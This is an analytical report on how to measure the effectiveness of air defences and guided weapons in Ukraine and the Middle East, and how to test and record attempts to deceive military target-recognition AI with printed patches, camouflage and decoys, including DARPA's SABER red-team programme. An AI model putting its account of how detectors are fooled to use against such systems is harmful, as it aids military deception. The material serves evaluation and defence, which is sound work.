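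Ukraine intercepted none of 23 Iskander-Ms on 6 July, according to Hindustan Times' *Ukraine's air shield depletes without US interceptors as Russia escalates attack*. On 14 July, it shot down five ballistic missiles, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Russia Fires 145 Aerial Weapons, Ukraine Intercepts 5 Ballistic Missiles*. New deliveries are a more likely explanation for the change than a redesigned interceptor, since engineers rarely complete a redesign in eight days. A Bloomberg analysis carried by Hindustan Times shows that interception rates against Iskander-Ms had broadly risen when President Zelensky announced new deliveries of Patriot interceptors. Bloomberg adds that Russia was also sending more Iskander-Ms per attack, so the same stock would have covered a smaller share of them.

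Russia also seems to have adapted. Welsch writes that Ukraine had still been intercepting many missiles despite the earlier manoeuvres, and that Russia has since made the final approach considerably steeper. After June, the effect of the steeper approach is hard to separate from the effect of Ukraine using fewer interceptors, because the two coincided.

### What the Ukrainian record leaves out

All of these rates are based on reports from Ukraine's air force. Welsch finds that his database usually differs from others by less than 3 percent, and by at most 10 percent. This agreement suggests that the figures were copied and added correctly, but databases built on the same daily reports will share any errors in them.

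When the sources diverge, the differences can be large, as they are for July 2026. The monitor lists 123 ballistic missiles and an interception rate of 28 percent. An AFP tally in The Moscow Times' *Russia Fired Record Number of Missiles at Ukraine in July* (2026) lists 126, with fewer than a third shot down. But Digi24's *Ucraina își adaptează tactica în fața atacurilor rusești cu rachete balistice* cites defence ministry figures of 195 launched, 29 intercepted and another 40 that missed their targets. Those figures give a rate of 15 percent if only interceptions count, and 35 percent if the missiles that missed count too.

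Part of the gap may come from the RM-48U, a missile that some counts group with the Iskander. *How many more missiles does Russia have* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) includes it in a total of 174 ballistic missiles for July, and reports 46 RM-48Us in the first 20 days. At that pace there would have been about 70 in July, almost exactly the difference between the monitor's count and the ministry's. This explanation is only a guess, and Shumlianskyi's total is still 21 below the ministry's.

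Ukraine's air force then stopped publishing the daily figures. Its last report to give a figure for ballistic missiles appeared on 8 August 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's Air Force faces backlash* (2026). The air force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said that when it reported shooting down none of 28, every headline repeated the failure and Russian media celebrated it. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that the change was a security measure. Both explanations may be true. The series ends just as the results become very bad, so an average of the published months will overstate how well the defence performed.

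Ihnat promised that monthly launch totals would continue, but the ministry's lists for September and October contain only the missiles destroyed, so outsiders have had to estimate how many were launched. UNIAN's *Українська ППО збила лише 8% російських балістичних ракет за три місяці* reports that Ukraine intercepted 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to late November, or 8 percent. The estimate, from a group called OSINT Frontline Data Lab, includes 248 ballistic and 83 hypersonic missiles.

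The numerator and denominator probably cover different sets of missiles. The 26 includes eight from September and 11 from October, the same numbers the ministry lists for Iskander-Ms and KN-23s alone. The ministry lists nine Zircons, which are hypersonic, separately. Dividing 26 by the 248 ballistic missiles gives 10.5 percent, and adding the nine Zircons to the 26 and dividing by 331 gives 10.6 percent. If the estimate of launches is right, the rate was therefore closer to 11 percent than 8, which is still the lowest in the table apart from September 2025.

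UNIAN also reports that Washington had not approved four batches of interceptors for Ukraine, including 28 interceptors due between September and November. If each of those 28 had been fired at a different missile with a 65 percent chance of hitting, they would have stopped about 18 more missiles and raised the interception rate from 8 to 13 percent. The delay weakened Ukraine's defense, but Russia was launching far more missiles than the four batches could have stopped.

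### Jammed shells and bombs

Jamming has had a more abrupt effect on weapons that steer by satellite. The Excalibur is an American artillery shell that finds its target with GPS, and Russian jammers drown out the faint signal it needs. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, told Congress in 2024 that 70 percent of Excaliburs hit their targets when Ukraine first used them and 6 percent did six weeks later. By his figures, the number of shells fired per hit rose from 1.4 to about 17.

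In May 2024 the Washington Post described confidential Ukrainian assessments that put the shell's hit rate below 10 percent and said Ukraine had stopped using it the year before. The assessments also said that JDAM kits, which turn ordinary bombs into GPS-guided ones, lost accuracy within weeks of reaching Ukraine early in 2023.

Patt did not give the number of shells or list the targets, so the crews' choice of shots could explain some of the fall or hide part of it. If crews saved their Excaliburs for places without jammers, the 6 percent figure would understate how much jamming affected the shell elsewhere.

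In May 2024 the US Air Force responded to the jamming by ordering a seeker that steers the long-range version of JDAM towards GPS jammers, much as North Vietnamese crews had learned to aim at American jamming. The order does not show how well the seeker works in combat. A bomb that destroys a jammer has not necessarily hit the target the jammer was protecting, so a count of hits per bomb would need to record which of the two the crew was aiming at.

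### Measuring the time to adapt

These two series can be used to put a number on how fast each side adapts. Two intervals are needed:

- The time to counter is how long it takes for a weapon to lose half its original success rate after the enemy first meets it.
- The time to recover runs from the countermeasure's first clear effect until the weapon has regained half of what it lost.

Excalibur's hit rate fell from 70 percent to 6 percent in six weeks. If it fell by a constant proportion each week, the weekly factor was (6/70)^(1/6), or 0.66, and the rate halved about every 12 days, but two data points are too few to check that assumption. The recovery time is even harder to estimate. About a year passed between the JDAM's first trouble in spring 2023 and the order for a new seeker, not counting the time to build, deliver and test it. The Americans needed a year or more to answer countermeasures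 that took the Russians weeks.

Patriot's interception rate fell from 37 to 6 percent, so the halfway point of its recovery was 21.5 percent. The rate was about 25 percent by November 2025, roughly two months after the low, and 40 percent by January. If the higher August figure of 44 percent is right, the halfway point is 25 percent, and the rate only just reached it in November.

Those two months may not measure adaptation. New software, more interceptors or Russian strikes closer to Kyiv's batteries could each have produced the same recovery, and the rise and fall of the rate through 2026 looks more like the effect of changing interceptor stocks than of each side adapting in turn. To measure how quickly each side adapts, an analyst would have to track success per engagement, which doesn't drop merely because a launcher is empty. Ukraine's air force presumably has that record. At the end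 of February 2026, Ukraine's defence minister announced an electronic system for reviewing each night's attacks, including the positions of the interceptor systems.

### Official claims and damage in Israel, Qatar and the Red Sea

Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel during their twelve-day war in June 2025. Israel's military put its interception rate at about 86 percent. Israel doesn't try to intercept missiles heading for open ground, so the rate depends on whether those missiles are included in the total. An analysis of radar data by researchers at Oregon State University, published in the Daily Telegraph after the war, indicated that six missiles had hit five Israeli military sites that the authorities had not disclosed. Israel censors reporting on such sites, so a count of damage based on news photographs would have missed them.

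American crews helped defend Israel and fired 100 to 150 THAAD high-altitude interceptors, according to press reports. That is about one for every four or five of the 550 missiles, but the total number of interceptors fired per missile was far higher, because Israeli forces and American warships also fired interceptors. Nobody has published a complete total.

A smaller attack in the same war can be checked more closely. On 23 June Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. President Trump said that defenders shot down 13 and left the other alone because it was heading somewhere harmless. In July the Associated Press published satellite images showing that a dome housing communications equipment was gone, and the Pentagon then acknowledged that one missile had hit the base. The official rate of 13 out of 14 may well be correct, but the last missile was not harmless,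 and an interception rate doesn't measure damage.

Damage counts can also test interception claims. The number of missiles or drones that hit something should not exceed the number launched minus the number claimed as intercepted. For June 2026, Kyiv Dialogue counts 571 Russian drones that Ukraine did not stop and 485 objects struck, which is consistent with the claims. The claims could still be somewhat inflated, because some drones get through without hitting anything, and one drone or its debris can damage two buildings.

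The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in 2026. Zelensky said that Ukraine received a third as many air defence missiles in the first half of that year as it had a year earlier, and Arab News' *Ukraine restricts data on Russian missile strikes as attacks surge* (2026) links the shortage of Patriot interceptors to the war. A change in Ukraine's interception rate may therefore reflect fighting in another region rather than Russian or Ukrainian skill.

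In the Red Sea, American warships have defended themselves and merchant shipping since late 2023 against drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, who control much of western Yemen. In January 2025 the admiral in charge of the Navy's surface ships said the ships had fired 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 missiles, about 20 missiles of other types and 160 shells from their main guns. The Navy has reported no hit on a warship. But the Houthis had sunk four merchant ships by July 2025, and many shipping companies kept sending their vessels round Africa. The defence looks excellent at protecting the destroyers but much less effective at keeping the route open.

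### The value of what an interception protects

Many commentators have complained about using multimillion-dollar missiles to shoot down cheap drones. *The Hidden Cost of a Missile* (Schuh, 2025) puts the price of an SM-2 at about $2.2 million and an SM-6 at about $4.3 million. It argues that these figures are too low, because they omit the ship, crew and fuel, and also beside the point, because the drone's target may be a destroyer worth $2.5 billion with hundreds of sailors aboard.

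Firing a $4.3 million missile pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing a $2.5 billion destroyer by 0.17 percentage points (4.3 / 2,500), without counting the value of the crew's lives. Schuh puts the Navy's total spending on munitions at nearly $1 billion, about 40 percent of the price of one destroyer. That spending was worth it if it lowered the chance of losing one ship by at least 40 percentage points.

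Almost any weapon is cheap compared with a destroyer, so this reasoning can justify too much. The useful comparison is with the next best way of protecting the ship. If a gun would stop the same drone 95 percent of the time and the missile 99 percent, the missile's benefit is the extra 4 percentage points. Schuh explains that captains use missiles first because guns only reach a drone when it is already close, and a miss leaves no second chance.

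For Ukraine the price of an interceptor is also the wrong cost. A crew should fire if

p × h × V > c + s,

where p is the chance that the interceptor works, h the chance that the incoming weapon would otherwise hit something, V the value of what it would destroy, c the interceptor's price and s whatever more the interceptor would be worth if the crew saved it. The United States agreed to sell Ukraine 500 of the newest Patriot interceptors for about $2.1 billion, or $4.2 million each. The Banderol, a light Russian cruise missile that does much of the damage to Ukraine's ports, costs about a tenth as much. If p is 65 percent, h is 50 percent and s is zero, a crew should still fire at a Banderol that threatens anything worth more than $13 million.

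But s is not zero when interceptors are scarce. A crew with only a few left may be right to let a Banderol through to a grain terminal and save its interceptors for the next Iskander, which only a Patriot can reliably stop. That choice lowers the night's interception rate but may not change the cost per interception.

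## What current tests of deceived military AI measure

Jamming satellite signals doesn't stop a drone that steers by its camera, but an enemy can try to use camouflage, decoys or printed patterns to deceive the software that recognises or follows its target. Researchers have measured such deception many times in laboratories, car parks and simulators, but hardly ever in combat. Their usual measure, the attack success rate, has the same weakness as missiles per kill, in that its value depends on which attempts are counted.

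### How a target recogniser reaches a decision

Automatic target recognition has three steps, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a report from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The software detects an object, classifies it (as a vehicle or a building, for example), and tracks it as it moves.

The detector processes a video one frame at a time. It draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The system then discards every box that scores below a threshold chosen in advance. With a lower threshold, the system finds more vehicles but raises more false alarms.

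A deception changes the decision only if it moves the score across the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a disguise that cuts a truck's score from 0.95 to 0.55 does not hide the truck, but a much smaller cut, from 0.55 to 0.45, does.

The steps that follow a detection vary. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined a search for a valuable enemy vehicle. Software analyses camera images, radar images and intercepted radio signals, another program combines the results, and a person reviews every reported find. An attack by a small drone in Ukraine involves far fewer steps. The operator usually picks the target, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), the military analyst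 Oleksii Hetman explains that the software compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the steering, without understanding the situation as an operator does.

Deception can enter a military AI system almost anywhere. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, marks eight entry points on a diagram of a typical system, from the scene in front of the sensor to the developers' training data. Most of the published tests below alter only the object or its surroundings, and they try to make the detector miss something real. Decoys, such as inflatable tanks, make it report something false. They may also fool the operator, in which case a better detector alone won't help.

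### What the attack success rate leaves out

The attack success rate is

successful attempts / all attempts,

where an attempt succeeds if the model gives the wrong output. Researchers often count only objects that the model recognises when nobody interferes. If it normally finds a share d of vehicles and the attack success rate among those is a, it finds d(1 - a) of them under attack. With d at 60 percent and a at 70 percent, it finds 18 percent. It misses the other 82 percent, but it would have missed 40 percent anyway.

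Weather alone can do a lot of this damage. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) measured a detector's mean average precision, a score that falls when the detector misses vehicles or raises false alarms. Simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in light cut the score from 56 to 34 percent without any deception.

A success rate per image also leaves out the rest of the encounter. In an invented example, a printed pattern fools a detector 90 percent of the time in a laboratory. In the field, the camera is close enough and the light suitable in only 30 percent of encounters, and the pattern then works 70 percent of the time. A heat sensor finds the vehicle in half of those cases, and the operator notices it in 40 percent of the rest. The pattern therefore hides the vehicle in 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.60, or about 6 percent of encounters.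 If only one vehicle in ten carries the pattern, it hides a vehicle in about 0.6 percent of all encounters. The laboratory test measures only the 90 percent, which is not used in this calculation.

Video gives the detector many chances. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if an attack succeeded 99 percent of the time, the detector would correctly identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, or in one frame out of 100 at 30 frames per second. If frames were independent, the chance of at least one detection in ten seconds would be 1 - 0.99^300, or 95 percent. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, just as missiles in one salvo tend to miss together. The detector might see the vehicle for a whole second and then lose it for several minutes. Researchers could settle this by reporting the longest run of missed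 frames as well as the share missed.

### Physical tests of altered objects

The RAND team tested printed patterns outdoors by driving a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (120 m), then running the footage through three detectors. To give the attack its best chance, they designed the patterns with full knowledge of the detectors. In digital tests, the patterns cut detection to nearly zero for all three. The printed versions stopped working above roughly 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. None of the detectors had a "Jeep" category, and one often labelled the Jeep a building, so better detectors might have been harder to fool even at low height.

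*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that distance mattered at much shorter range, using 540 frames from a phone camera. The printed pattern lost effect with distance and in brighter light, and the detector's average precision rose from 60 percent at 0 m to 85 percent at 9 m. One defence that did well on digital images fell behind several others in the physical test because it tended to mistake people for printed patterns.

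Woo and Lee's results depend heavily on the choice of measure. They pasted patterns onto aerial images of cars and recorded both the detector's precision and the average drop in its confidence.

| Pattern on the car's roof (digital test) | Mean average precision | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | none |
| Random | 20% | 29% |
| Designed to fool the detector | 6% | 73% |
| Designed with simulated weather | 4% | 54% |

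Woo and Lee conclude from the fall in confidence that simulating weather during the design did not help. But measured by precision, the patterns designed with simulated weather did more damage in every comparison they report. They also attribute the loss of precision mainly to the designed patterns, although a random pattern on the roof accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. Without the random pattern as a control, all 50 points would appear to result from the design.

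Another ranking reversed when the tests moved to real cars. Patterns laid around the car worked best digitally, cutting confidence by 86 percent, but printed versions cut it by only 57 and 25 percent. Patterns on the roof cut it by 66 to 80 percent on a side street and by 25 to 79 percent in a car park. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors of placement and angle spoil a pattern on the ground, while one on the roof moves with the car. The physical figures are probably not new, since Woo and Lee credit them in their table to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues.

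The digital and physical percentages are not strictly comparable. In the digital test, Woo and Lee had each image with and without the pattern, so they could calculate the fall in confidence for each car and average the results. Outdoors, they had to divide the average confidence in frames with the pattern by the average in frames without it. If the light was worse on the day they filmed the pattern, any loss of confidence caused by the light would be counted as an effect of the pattern.

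Printing weakened the attack less in *ARMOR* (2026), which tests a training method meant to make aerial detectors more robust. The printed pattern was nearly as effective as the digital one. An undefended detector gave the car a confidence of 0.01, compared with 0.38 for a detector with ordinary extra training and 0.75 for one trained by the new method. The motion-blur tests used palm-sized pull-back cars because driving real cars fast in a small space was unsafe.

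Scale models are common in these tests. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) tests camouflage on a 1:18 model car and reports success rates of 66, 73 and 71 percent against three families of detector. These rates are lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones. A 1:18 model 2 m from the camera looks as large as a real car at 36 m, but the test leaves out the effect of haze over the longer distance.

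*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100 percent success, the most impressive result, from one of the smallest tests. The test used an 18 cm printed car in front of photographs projected onto a whiteboard. The paper states that there were too few images to report average precision reliably. Even ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 69 percent. In one version of the test, the detector's confidence scores for the car were given only as "below 0.55", so a lower threshold might have turned some successes into detections.

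### Hit rates of AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's attack drones have produced much more field data than any of these experiments, most of which concerns jamming. A pilot flies a first-person-view drone by watching its video, and jamming can cut the link as the drone nears its target. With AI terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target while the link still works, and the software follows it from there. The hit rate therefore measures how well the software tracks the target the pilot chose, and a hit on an inflatable tank counts as a success.

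In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), one pilot says he could not have hit a target 20 km away without the guidance. Reuters says the target appeared to be a Russian tank. That uncertainty doesn't affect a count of hits, but a count of destroyed tanks would require confirming what the target was.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. It interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but by its own ranges, the improvement could be anywhere from 3.5-fold to 8-fold.

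The starting hit rate is also in dispute. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most units hit 30 to 50 percent of their targets and new pilots as few as 10 percent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. A rate of 70 to 80 percent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times that of most units. The official predicted that AI-guided drones would hit around 80 percent.

Manufacturers' claims are hard to reconcile with that baseline. The head of The Fourth Law, which makes a guidance module called TFL-1, told UNITED24 Media in September 2025 that the module made strikes two to four times as effective for 10 percent more cost. That would cut the cost per hit to between 28 and 55 percent of what it was. But a fourfold gain is possible only if at most a quarter of drones hit before, so a unit that already hit 30 percent of the time couldn't achieve it. RBC-Ukraine, relaying a report in Le Monde,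 says that all of the module's first ten test launches hit. As with the whiteboard test, ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate of 69 percent, and test launches may not resemble combat.

In 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a state body that supports defence technology, ran a more informative test of drone modules from seven companies, described in RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 m away and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. A company passed if it scored two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven did.

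All seven companies faced the same task, which makes the results easier to compare than combat reports. But a pass is weak evidence about any one module. A module that hits with probability p passes with probability 3p² - 2p³, which is 50 percent for one that hits half the time and about 90 percent for one that hits 80 percent of the time. Six passes out of seven would be typical of modules that hit about three quarters of the time. That is close to the CSIS range, but it applies only to test conditions.

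The same article reports that hits on enemy targets using AI guidance have risen tenfold since the start of the year, but it doesn't give the number of launches. If launches also rose tenfold, the modules' hit rate is no better than in January. CSIS puts purchases of AI-enhanced drones in 2024 at 10,000, compared with nearly two million drones built that year, so wider use could easily explain a tenfold rise in hits.

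A Ukrainian drone operator told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. An industry figure quoted there thought Russia had done better by controlling its drones through fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed. A fair test would therefore compare AI guidance with cable as well as with an ordinary radio link. It would also have to account for which missions and crews use the AI modules. Crews may save the modules for heavily jammed targets, which would make the modules look worse than they are, or commanders may give them to their best crews, which would make them look better.

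There are no counts of how often recognition software is deceived. CSIS writes that the Russian and Ukrainian armies both use inflatable tanks, false artillery and camouflage, and that these confuse algorithms and human operators alike. It also says that AI software counters decoys that deceive the human eye. Both statements could be true of different decoys, but CSIS gives no numbers for either. Ukraine's air defences report shooting down thousands of decoy drones, but those reports don't show whether the crew or its software mistook a decoy for an attack drone, or whether the crew knowingly fired at a decoy.

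### What official programmes ask evaluators to measure

American test guidance has been slow to cover deception. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of Air Force testing, recommended that ordinary cyber tests also attack the AI component. In March 2025 Bastian compared the Defense Department's AI testing with the six phases in its 2020 guidebook for cyber tests. He listed partial AI equivalents for the first three phases, such as isolated searches for vulnerabilities, and none for the last three, which include a full adversarial assessment.

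Bastian manages SABER for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programme is building a team to attack military AI in realistic exercises, using physical, cyber and electronic methods and attacks on the model itself. DARPA says researchers usually test such attacks under "relatively pristine control" and that the risks in real operations remain largely unknown. SABER covers systems that detect and classify, and DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models.

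The exercises measure how well a whole system does its job. In one, a ground vehicle drives itself across terrain, and the evaluators record its average speed. In the other, a drone flies reconnaissance or strike missions, and they record how often it succeeds. If B is performance without an attack and N is performance under attack, then

P = N / B

is the share of performance that survives. The evaluators combine P with the time T and the cost C of producing the attack, both normalised, into a score for the attacking team:

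R = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C),

where the weights add up to one. The plan calls for R to rise by 10, 20 and then 40 percent above its starting value over nine months.

Speed and mission success are much closer to what a commander cares about than confidence scores. But R can improve without any further harm to the vehicle. Suppose an attack halves the vehicle's speed, so P is 0.5, and T is 0.4 and C is 0.3. With equal weights, R is 2.5. If the team then halves its time and cost without slowing the vehicle further, R rises to 3.5, a 41 percent gain that would meet the final goal.

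Bastian's slides list the mission failure rate as N for the drone, so P would rise as attacks improved. Using the success rate under attack instead avoids this. The slides also call 1/R a proxy for security risk, but 1/R falls when attacks become cheaper, faster or more damaging, so it is more like a measure of security. Anyone using SABER's results should ask for P, T and C separately.

Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems were working on the programme a year after Bastian's presentation, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The two companies are to assess ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years.

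### Whether laboratory results overstate or understate the risk

RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the American military than academic research implies. The attacker has to learn about the model, place a large enough pattern where the camera can see it, and deceive the other sensors. Simpler methods may also work better. In a test of software that identifies speakers, a sophisticated attack cut accuracy from 82 to 70 percent, while adding static cut it to 56 percent and reducing the sampling rate cut it to 32 percent. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise argues that an attacker with access to the network will often find an ordinary cyber attack more practical.

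Defenders can also adapt. Zhang and colleagues simulated metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, which cut a detector's precision from 57 to 32 percent. After they retrained it on such images, its precision was 56 percent. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues more broadly that organisations can often manage the danger through the design of the whole system, without making the model robust.

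This reply works only if someone notices the deception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a software fix takes days to weeks to develop and hours to install, and that retraining personnel takes weeks. They describe the time to detect an attack as "highly variable" and partly dependent on luck. When the detector misses a vehicle, it produces no alert for anyone to investigate.

People who think the tests understate the risk point out that most use a fixed attack, while a real enemy would try several and keep the best. The enemy may not need to know the model. In RAND's experiment with small images, an attack designed with full knowledge of the model cut accuracy from 73 to 8 percent, and one designed with no knowledge of the model or its training data cut it to 18 percent. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that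 patterns designed against two detectors also worked on others, and still worked after printing. Real enemies can also combine methods, but Bastian said in 2025 that no work had yet combined physical, cyber, electronic and AI attacks as realistic testing would require.

RAND's case is strongest for the situation it studied, surveillance from a distance with several sensors and a human reviewer. It is weaker for the small drones that have spread since 2022, which carry fewer sensors and end their flight within a few metres of the target, well inside the distance at which printed patterns worked on the Jeep. But a pattern has only the last seconds of the drone's flight to take effect, and by then the pilot has already chosen the target. No published test shows whether these limits on the pattern outweigh the drones' vulnerabilities.

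Decoys are the larger gap because RAND left them for later work. Suppose a detector finds all ten real vehicles in an area but also reports 90 decoys. If reviewers make no mistakes but have time to check only 50 of the 100 alerts, they will confirm about five real vehicles, and the decoys will have protected the rest. Yet in a test that counted only hidden vehicles, the enemy's attack success rate would be zero.

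## Designing a field record of attempts to deceive military AI

An army that wants to know how often the enemy deceives its recognition software has to keep its own record. The record should start from the objects the system could have detected, and include independent evidence of what each object was and enough detail about the software and conditions to allow fair comparisons. A list of weapons fired and targets hit would be the easiest record to keep, but it would repeat most of the errors in the missile counts from Vietnam.

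### Count objects, including those the system ignored

The missile counts left out aircraft that crews never fired on, such as the B-52s that North Vietnamese crews mistook for F-4s and let pass. For an AI system, the record should have one event for each object that comes within the sensor's view on a mission, at a distance where the system ought to recognise it. The object may be a real vehicle, a decoy or anything else, and it counts once per mission, however many video frames show it. If three drones pass the same truck, the record has three events with the same identification number, so that analysts can also count trucks.

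The record also has to include decisions not to engage. A missile crew knows when it is holding fire, but recognition software gives an object a low score and moves on to the next frame. Engineers can capture these cases by setting a second, lower threshold for logging, such as 0.1 in a system that reports objects scoring above 0.5. Analysts can then tell a disguise that barely works, with a score of 0.45, from one that hides the vehicle almost completely. The record needs another source for objects that score below 0.1.

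Suppose a system meets 100 real vehicles and 100 decoys in a month. It fires one weapon at each of 60 vehicles and 10 decoys and hits 30 vehicles, so it uses 70 / 30 = 2.3 weapons per hit. The enemy then introduces a new disguise. The next month the system meets the same numbers of vehicles and decoys, but it fires at only 20 vehicles and 5 decoys, again with one weapon each. It hits 12 vehicles, so it uses 25 / 12 = 2.1 weapons per hit.

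| | Engaged | Not engaged | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real vehicles, first month | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Real vehicles, second month | 20 | 80 | 12 |
| Decoys, first month | 10 | 90 | |
| Decoys, second month | 5 | 95 | |

Weapons per hit has improved by about a tenth, while the number of vehicles hit has fallen by 60 percent. Officers with only a list of weapons and hits would also notice the fall, but might attribute it to fewer enemy vehicles on the roads. The table rules that out, because the number of real vehicles the system left alone doubled from 40 to 80.

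In the table, the share of vehicles hit is the share engaged times the share of those engaged that are hit, or 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 in the first month and 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 in the second. The weapon hit a slightly larger share of the vehicles it was fired at in the second month, so the whole drop comes from the system recognising or choosing to engage fewer vehicles.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the U.S. Department of Defense's rules for testing such systems, calls for two measures that fit this table. Precision is the share of the system's positive identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets it finds. If the system engages everything it identifies as a vehicle, precision falls from 86 to 80 percent while recall falls from 60 to 20 percent, so a briefing that gave only precision would leave out most of the decline in performance.

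Precision also depends on how many decoys the enemy puts out. With 400 decoys in the first month instead of 100, the same software would have engaged 40 of them, and its precision would have been 60 percent. Recall and the share of decoys engaged would not have changed.

### Establish what each object was

Analysts can't use the system's own labels to determine what objects it encountered. In the example, the system labeled all 70 objects it engaged in the first month as vehicles, so its labels show no engagements with decoys.

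The Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War is hard to judge because nobody planned for independent evidence. American crews fired Patriots at Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, but the Army did not collect performance data, according to *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In about 9 percent of engagements there was strong evidence of a kill, such as a disabled Scud containing Patriot fragments. In another 16 percent there was weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that the Patriot had come close. Earlier that year the Patriot's project manager had claimed success against 70 percent of the Scuds, but GAO found that the two main documents behind the claim did not support it.

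Some of the signs that Army evaluators counted as proof of a Patriot kill could appear without a hit. Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up in flight and landed with warheads that failed to explode. Comparing engaged and unengaged Scuds would have exposed the problem, which is another reason to log objects that the system does not engage.

Physical examination is the best evidence where investigators can reach the object. Army Aviation magazine describes an American team that studied the damage to several downed aircraft. Intelligence officers, relying on human sources, had misidentified the weapons that hit them. The team identified the right ones, the Army adopted new protective measures, and fewer aircraft were lost.

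Most targets of military AI lie behind enemy lines, so much of the evidence has to come from video. Ukraine's ePoints scheme, which rewards drone units for confirmed hits, requires at least two videos for each claim, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). One usually comes from the attacking drone, and another may come from a surveillance drone. An agency outside the reporting unit then checks the claim, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes in *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes*.

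Two videos from ordinary cameras are weaker evidence than they seem, because an inflatable tank can look real in both. A heat camera is a better check, and so is a second visit the next day, when a real tank may have burned and an inflatable one will have collapsed. Poor footage is also weak evidence. A professor used 140 television videos to argue that the Patriot had failed, but experts told GAO (1992) that the videos were an unreliable way to count hits and misses, partly because they didn't show depth.

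People can also alter the footage. The Institute for the Study of War reports in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* that Russian commanders have punished subordinates who used AI-altered footage to cover up poor performance. Storing the file as it arrives from the drone, before the unit can edit it, would make this harder.

Some objects will remain unidentified, so each entry should record the quality of its evidence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that people who report AI failures mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. Analysts can then calculate the results twice, once from the known cases and once with the estimates included. The paper also recommends linking the first report to later ones by an identification number, because facts emerge gradually.

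### Sort the outcomes

Most events fit one of two correct outcomes or one of six kinds of failure or interruption. A list of weapons and hits would omit or misclassify nearly all of them.

| Outcome | What happened | Where it would appear in a list of weapons and hits |
|---|---|---|
| Real target engaged | The system recognised it and attacked | As a hit or a miss |
| Decoy left alone | The system ignored it | Nowhere |
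| Real target missed | The system gave no report | Nowhere |
| Decoy engaged | The system attacked a fake | As a miss, or as a hit if nobody checks |
| Wrong object engaged | The system attacked, for example, a civilian lorry or a friendly vehicle | As a hit or a miss |
| Delay | The system recognised the target later than a set limit | As an ordinary shot, or nowhere if the target escaped |
| Human override | The operator rejected or replaced the system's choice | As the operator's shot, or nowhere |
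| System switched off | The object passed while the AI was off | Nowhere |

Each event goes into one row, so the rows add up to the number of objects presented. When two rows apply, as with a late alert that the operator then rejects, the event goes into the row for whichever factor decided the result.

The record should include any delay in locking on, in seconds. A drone flying at 25 metres per second that locks on eight seconds late has travelled another 200 metres, which may take it past the target.

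Analysts can judge an override only by checking what the object was. Suppose operators reject 20 alerts in a week, and later evidence shows that 15 of the objects were decoys and five were real vehicles. The operators saved 15 weapons and let five vehicles go. If the record listed only the 20 overrides, nobody could tell whether the operators were correcting the software or adding errors.

### Record the version and the conditions

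On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a software error that grew the longer the system ran. After running for more than 100 hours, the battery looked for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. Two weeks earlier, Israel had sent the Army data showing that the system lost some accuracy as it ran.

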